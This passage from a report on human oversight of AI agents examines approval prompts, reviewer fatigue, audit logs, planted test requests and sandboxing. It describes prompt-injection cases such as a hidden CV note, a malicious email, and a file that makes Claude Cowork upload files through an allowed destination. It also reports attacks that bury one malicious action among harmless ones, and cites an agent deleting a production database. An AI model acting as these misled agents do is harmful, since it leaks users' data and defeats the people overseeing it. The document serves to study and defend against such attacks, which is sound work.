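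In the GitHub attack, the approver has to suspect that an attacker's text has misled the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice this kind of manipulation. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three tasks with an AI agent, drawn from nine scenarios. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV made a hiring assistant favour that candidate. In another, a malicious email made a mail assistant send out private information and delete the evidence.

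After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants were not approving individual actions. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, and 2.7% could describe the attack. The share who noticed something rose to 20.0% with a small warning beside every response, and to 25.0% with a dialog that stopped the work when the output was suspicious and required acknowledgment.

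That last condition is the closest to a request from a monitor, because the dialog appeared only when something was wrong. Even so, three-quarters of participants reported nothing unusual. The dialog helped much more when the output was easy to check. It raised the share who noticed the problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the mail assistant. Evidence spread over an agent's earlier steps is hard to check unless the request brings it together.

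Warnings also often increased trust in the agent among people who missed the attack, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Li and colleagues give inconsistent numbers for how many people saw each type of warning (about 100 each in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the exact differences between warning types are uncertain, but the low overall rates are less in doubt.

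The same problem occurs in other software. The opening disclaimer imitated cookie-consent banners, and only 24% of participants confirmed having noticed it. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid little attention to Android permission requests and less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them. Most users also ignored browsers' early warnings about insecure websites. Wang and colleagues recount that some people wanted to abolish these warnings, but researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. Many more users then heeded them.

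### Should a person or a program decide?

Wang and colleagues treat that history as an example to follow. They argue that people must take part in an agent's security decisions, partly because no model can supply the missing information. They also argue that a user's instructions are often too vague to judge every action against, and that planted text that fooled an agent may also fool a model reviewing it. A rule written by a person, such as permission to read one folder, states what is allowed, so nothing has to be inferred.

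They also cite industry practice, noting that as of April 2026 none of the 21 agent systems they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This argument is now weaker. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions such as a configuration for health data. Auto mode can return to manual approval, but in ordinary use no person decides on each action.

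The argument about planted text also applies to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An automatic check at least doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's check doesn't read the web pages and files where attackers plant instructions.

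Although their conclusions differ, both sides want people to review some high-risk actions. Wang and colleagues say the current stream of prompts turns users into "OK-button machines". They would let low-risk actions run automatically and ask a person about high-risk ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier post, it wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The two sides disagree mainly about the cases in between, where an action may be harmful and it isn't obvious whether the user wanted it.

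The evidence favours the automatic check by a wide margin on clearly dangerous commands, but it is much weaker on questions of permission. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its check had missed, the check had detected the danger in most of them but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history. Ji and colleagues built their test around the same kind of uncertainty. The user can resolve it immediately if the approval request makes them notice it.

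### What this means for rare requests about earlier steps

Many history-dependent violations are actions that exceed what the agent was permitted to do. Sending report.csv to the auditor, for example, is harmful only if it goes beyond "summary totals only". Claude Code's automatic check is poorly suited to judging this because it doesn't see the tools' results, so it may be unable to tell whether the file contains individual rows or only totals.

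The check can catch a problem that is visible in the agent's own calls. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

A person will do better only with the right evidence and enough attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that approval requests should be rare, using the example of two imagined monitors. One sends its reviewer five requests a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the second monitor's reviewer is so used to clicking "approve" that a malicious one gets through, even though that monitor seems safer. Letting a program handle routine actions would therefore leave reviewers more attention for requests that depend on the agent's past steps.

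The early-session results from Anthropic's experiment show that making requests rare is not enough to get approvers to review them. Rarity can also make reviewing harder, because someone who no longer answers routine requests may have no idea what the agent has been doing. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one person described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. When a request arrives, such an approver has to rely on it for the whole history.

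Alertness from an earlier problem may not last either. In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code. They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results give little reason to expect that seeing a real violation will keep an approver careful a month later.

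People will probably also answer a rare request from habit if it appears in the same box as the routine prompts, with the same buttons. Practitioners say they take extra care with deletions, but an ordinary email won't prompt that care. The top of the request has to show that the monitor found a conflict with an earlier step, and which step it was.

Whether asking is better than refusing depends on how well the approver reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, a monitor like the one Hossain and colleagues tested flags about 9 real violations and 41 harmless actions. The second row of the table uses the testers' results on commands the automatic check had blocked, and assumes the testers would approve harmless requests at Claude Code's usual rate of 97%. The third row uses results from the volunteers who saw the evidence arranged around the user's restriction.

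| Response to the 50 flagged actions | Violations that go ahead | Harmless actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 0 of 9 | 0 of 41 |
| Ask approvers like Anthropic's testers | about 8 of 9 | about 40 of 41 |
| Ask approvers like the volunteers with full evidence | about 2 of 9 | about 35 of 41 |

Asking the first kind of approver allows about 5 harmless actions that would otherwise be blocked for every violation it lets through, and asking the second kind allows about 16. Asking is therefore worthwhile if a violation does less than about 5 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked action in the first case, or about 16 times in the second. Real approvers probably fall between the two, since they would see fewer violations than the volunteers did but more than the testers.

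A duplicate calendar invitation might meet either standard. Posting the passwords from .env would meet neither.

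## Testing the review and keeping its volume manageable

An organisation has to measure how carefully its own approvers read, because it can't learn this from published studies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons and its partners, makes the result part of how a bank describes each agent. The draft puts an agent in tier T2 if a person approves every material action. If the log shows that people accept nearly everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3 whatever its settings, alongside agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they need it.

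### What the approval log can reveal

The draft's evidence that people really review requests includes decision time, the share of requests they edit or refuse, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. Each of these measures can mislead, and the draft gives no thresholds and doesn't specify which patterns in a log show careful review.

Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions are more complex. Decision time should be measured from when the approver opens the request, because time since sending mostly reflects the wait in the queue. In a study by Yu and colleagues, code reviewers took longer to respond as they gained experience, but their comments shrank from 18.6 words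 per review to 13.5. Even time since opening can include a phone call, and an approver who immediately notices 214 invoice rows may be right to refuse within seconds.

A low refusal rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because most requests are harmless. Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long runs of approvals, but a run of 100 proves little if 1% of requests are harmful. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes would then have a 37% chance of approving any given 100 requests in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). A change in one person's behaviour is more informative, especially if two measures change together. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with steady rates commented about as much as before.

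Fewer refusals can also mean that people are supervising in another way. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced Claude Code users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

The edit rate is how often approvers change a request before allowing it, for example by removing a recipient. A sensible edit is good evidence that the approver read the request, because it is hard to make one without reading. But a better agent needs fewer edits, and the rate is always zero if the approval box offers only "allow" and "refuse".

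The system can also record whether the approver opened the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the invoice case, whether the approver opened report.csv or the step that selected the raw rows matters much more than the total number of clicks. Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it. A well-designed request also puts the deciding fact on the first screen, so a careful approver has less reason to open anything.

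A more direct check is to have a second person answer a sample of past requests without seeing the first answers, since people tend to agree with a judgement they have already seen. A random sample will usually miss rare bad approvals. If 3 of 850 approvals were harmful, a random sample of 50 would have only about a one in six chance of including any of them. The sample should therefore favour irreversible actions and unusually quick approvals.

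The second reader may disagree only because they tolerate less risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three reviewers and labelled 125 actions by a coding agent. The "cautious" reviewer considered 45 safe, and the "pragmatic" one 87. Model personas are a poor substitute for people, but human colleagues differ in this way too. A second reader who disagrees should therefore name the fact the first reader missed. If there isn't one, the organisation probably needs a clearer rule rather than a more careful approver.

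Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. For example, an approver with a target of refusing 2% of requests can meet it by refusing at random.

### Planted requests with a known error

A planted request tests directly whether people catch errors. The software inserts a request with a material mistake, records the reviewer's answer and blocks the action either way. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers used the same idea.

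A test of how well people review requests triggered by history-dependent rules must place the mistake in the connection between the action and an earlier step. An obviously destructive command would only show whether people notice destructive commands. For example, a test request might quote the instruction "summary totals only", name an approved recipient and attach a file that the agent copied from individual invoices. The request must contain enough evidence for a careful reader to find the mistake, or a miss will show only that the request was poor. Some tests should also put a wrong summary above correct evidence, to see whether approvers check the summary against the evidence.

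The system has to keep these tests out of the agent's trace. Otherwise, a rule that checks for an earlier approval could count a test approval and let a real action through. Approvers should also learn that a request was a test soon after they answer it, before they act on false information, for example by phoning the auditor.

Suppose a team answers 60 planted requests and catches 45, or 75%. With so few tests, the team's long-run catch rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

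[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the team catches 45 of 60 planted requests (p = 0.75, n = 60), the interval runs from 62.8% to 84.2%. If real harmful requests were as easy to catch as the planted ones, the team would approve between 1.6 and 3.7 of every 10 real ones. A bank that requires an 80% catch rate could not tell from this result whether the team meets it. If the team caught 39 of 60 in the next quarter, the fall of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tests.

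Results for individuals are even less precise. If six people each answered ten of the tests, someone who caught seven would have an interval from 40% to 89%, which is far too wide for judging that person. The team's interval would also be somewhat too narrow, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

A reviewer who refuses every request will catch all 60 planted errors, so the catch rate needs to be reported with the share of ordinary requests that reviewers wrongly refuse. The tests may also keep people more alert than they would otherwise be, because adding 60 of them to 1,000 requests with 10 real violations raises the share of bad requests from 1% to 6.6%. That alertness is a good reason to continue the tests, but the catch rate may fall if they stop. The tests should be spread over the whole working day, because Anthropic found that testers caught far fewer dangerous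 commands late in long sessions.

The MLCommons draft leaves open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. It also calls for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or more training. This is fairer than a penalty and gives approvers less reason to describe the tests to each other.

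### What 1,000 requests cost

The table applies the results from the user study by Hossain and colleagues to 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful:

| | Short description only | Full evidence, arranged around the user's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 10 × 55.0% = 5.5 | 10 × 24.2% = 2.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 990 × 10/120 = 82.5 | 990 × 17/120 = 140.3 |
| Reviewer time | 1,000 × 16.3 s = 4.5 hours | 1,000 × 33.2 s = 9.2 hours |

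The fuller request prevents about three harmful approvals. Preventing each one takes about 1.5 extra hours of review and causes 19 more wrongful refusals. That is worthwhile if the harm is a leak of bank details and a refusal only delays an email. With either version, only about one refusal in 20 stops something harmful, so people will often have a fair complaint when approvers refuse their work.

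These rates come from a study in which half the requests were harmful. When only 1% are harmful, approvers will probably refuse fewer harmless requests and miss more harmful ones. If they behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would approve 8.6 of the 10 harmful requests. At the approval rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code's permission prompts, 93% and later 97%, they would refuse between 30 and 69 harmless ones. The estimate of hours is probably also too low, because a few long decisions raise the average above the median.

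*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewers' available time. A team with five hours a week for 1,000 requests can read the short descriptions but not the full evidence. If they needed the full evidence, the reviewers would have to skip some requests or read all of them less carefully.

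*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an overloaded reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, then the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each additional request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 actions for review let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best setting sent 64% of all actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous actions through. These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve and a deliberately hard set of actions, so they don't show how many requests a real team can handle.

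An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, a monitor that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A monitor that sent 26% of routine actions let no attacks succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

### Ways to reduce the number of requests

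The first step is to count requests by rule. Suppose 600 of 1,000 come from the rule that stops a public comment after the agent has read any private file, and approvers allow 597. The organisation could narrow the rule to ignore private files without secrets, but it would lose protection if someone later put a password in one of those files. The rule's author should first run the old and new versions on stored traces and check that the new one still stops the three comments that approvers refused. Someone should also read a sample of the other 597, because the log looks the same whether the approver was careless or the request was a false alarm.

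Merging repeated requests also helps. An agent that emails the same file to 12 colleagues may trigger 12 requests for the same decision, and one request can list all 12 messages. Mitchell and colleagues describe a broader version, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This makes related actions easier to compare, but one careless approval can release all of them, and a bad item is easy to overlook in a long list. The first message also has to wait until the agent has prepared the last. Merging is safest when limited to requests that involve the same rule, the same data and recipients with the same permissions. The approver should be able to remove individual items, and the approval should cover only the exact actions listed.

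A person can also approve the agent's plan once instead of each step. A plan is easier to understand than a stream of commands, but the agent writes it before reading the material that might mislead it. In the GitHub attack, the plan might be "read new issues, look at the relevant files and post replies", which covers every action in the attack. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan can therefore replace requests for routine steps that the plan names exactly, but the history-dependent rules must stay active while the agent carries it out.

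Sandboxing reduces the number of approval requests by limiting what the agent can reach. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Inside the sandbox, commands can read files and can write within the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. With open network access, a misled agent could send out secret keys, and with unrestricted file access, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

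An equal cut would reduce the 1,000 requests to 160. Approvers could read those with full evidence in about an hour and a half, a third of the time 1,000 short descriptions would take. But Anthropic's figure covers ordinary permission prompts, and requests about an agent's past steps may not fall by nearly as much.

A sandbox can also stop harm that an approver would allow. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An employee who trusted the prompt could well have approved the action, but a block on outside connections works whether or not the employee trusts the prompt.

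A sandbox doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing the connections it allows. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the sandbox had to permit connections to Anthropic's own service. A hidden instruction in a file made Claude use an attacker's access key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use an outside key. The GitHub agent has the same weakness, because it needs access to GitHub to do its job and the attacker's public comment also goes there. A sandbox therefore can't replace the rule about private files.

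Sandboxing also reduces what other software can observe. Some companies' security tools could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the event logs Anthropic offers instead are available only afterwards. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and outside tool servers run directly on the user's computer. A sandbox's settings can also allow too much access. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let it write to production systems.

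All these cuts happen once, while the number of agents may keep growing. Using Naito's model with a fixed number of reviewer hours, a permanent cut delays overload by:

years gained = ln(1 / (1 − cut)) / ln(1 + annual growth)

If requests double every year, they return to their original volume 2.6 years after an 84% cut. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and academic journals, which can't control how many people submit work, but an organisation can limit how many requests its own agents send per day. Agents that reach the limit have to wait or choose actions that need no approval, so some work takes longer.

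### What to record for each decision

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision, its reason and any escalation. Measuring the review takes a few more details:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Rule, its version and the reason it fired | find the rules that cause the most requests |
| Exact request on the approver's screen, with fingerprints of attached files | let a second reader judge the same evidence |
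| Approver and their authority over the matter | check that the right person answered |
| Times of sending, opening and answering | separate waiting from reading |
| Evidence opened, and any edits | look for signs of active review |
| Answer, with a short reason for refusals and high-stakes approvals | find out which fact decided the matter |
| Reminders, escalations and timeouts | detect overload |
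| Whether the action ran, and any later correction or harm | compare decisions with their results |
| Whether the request was a planted test | keep tests out of the trace and the ordinary statistics |

Asking approvers for a written reason every time would mostly produce copied phrases. The organisation should restrict who can see results for individual approvers, or managers may use the log to rank them by speed.

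### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that sorts GitHub issues probably would not.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duty as requiring overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Besides an approval button, the approver therefore needs enough evidence to interpret the action, the ability to stop it by refusing, and a way to reverse mistakes where possible.

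These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or reading time, so a company whose approvers caught 45 of 60 planted errors would have to argue that this is effective oversight.
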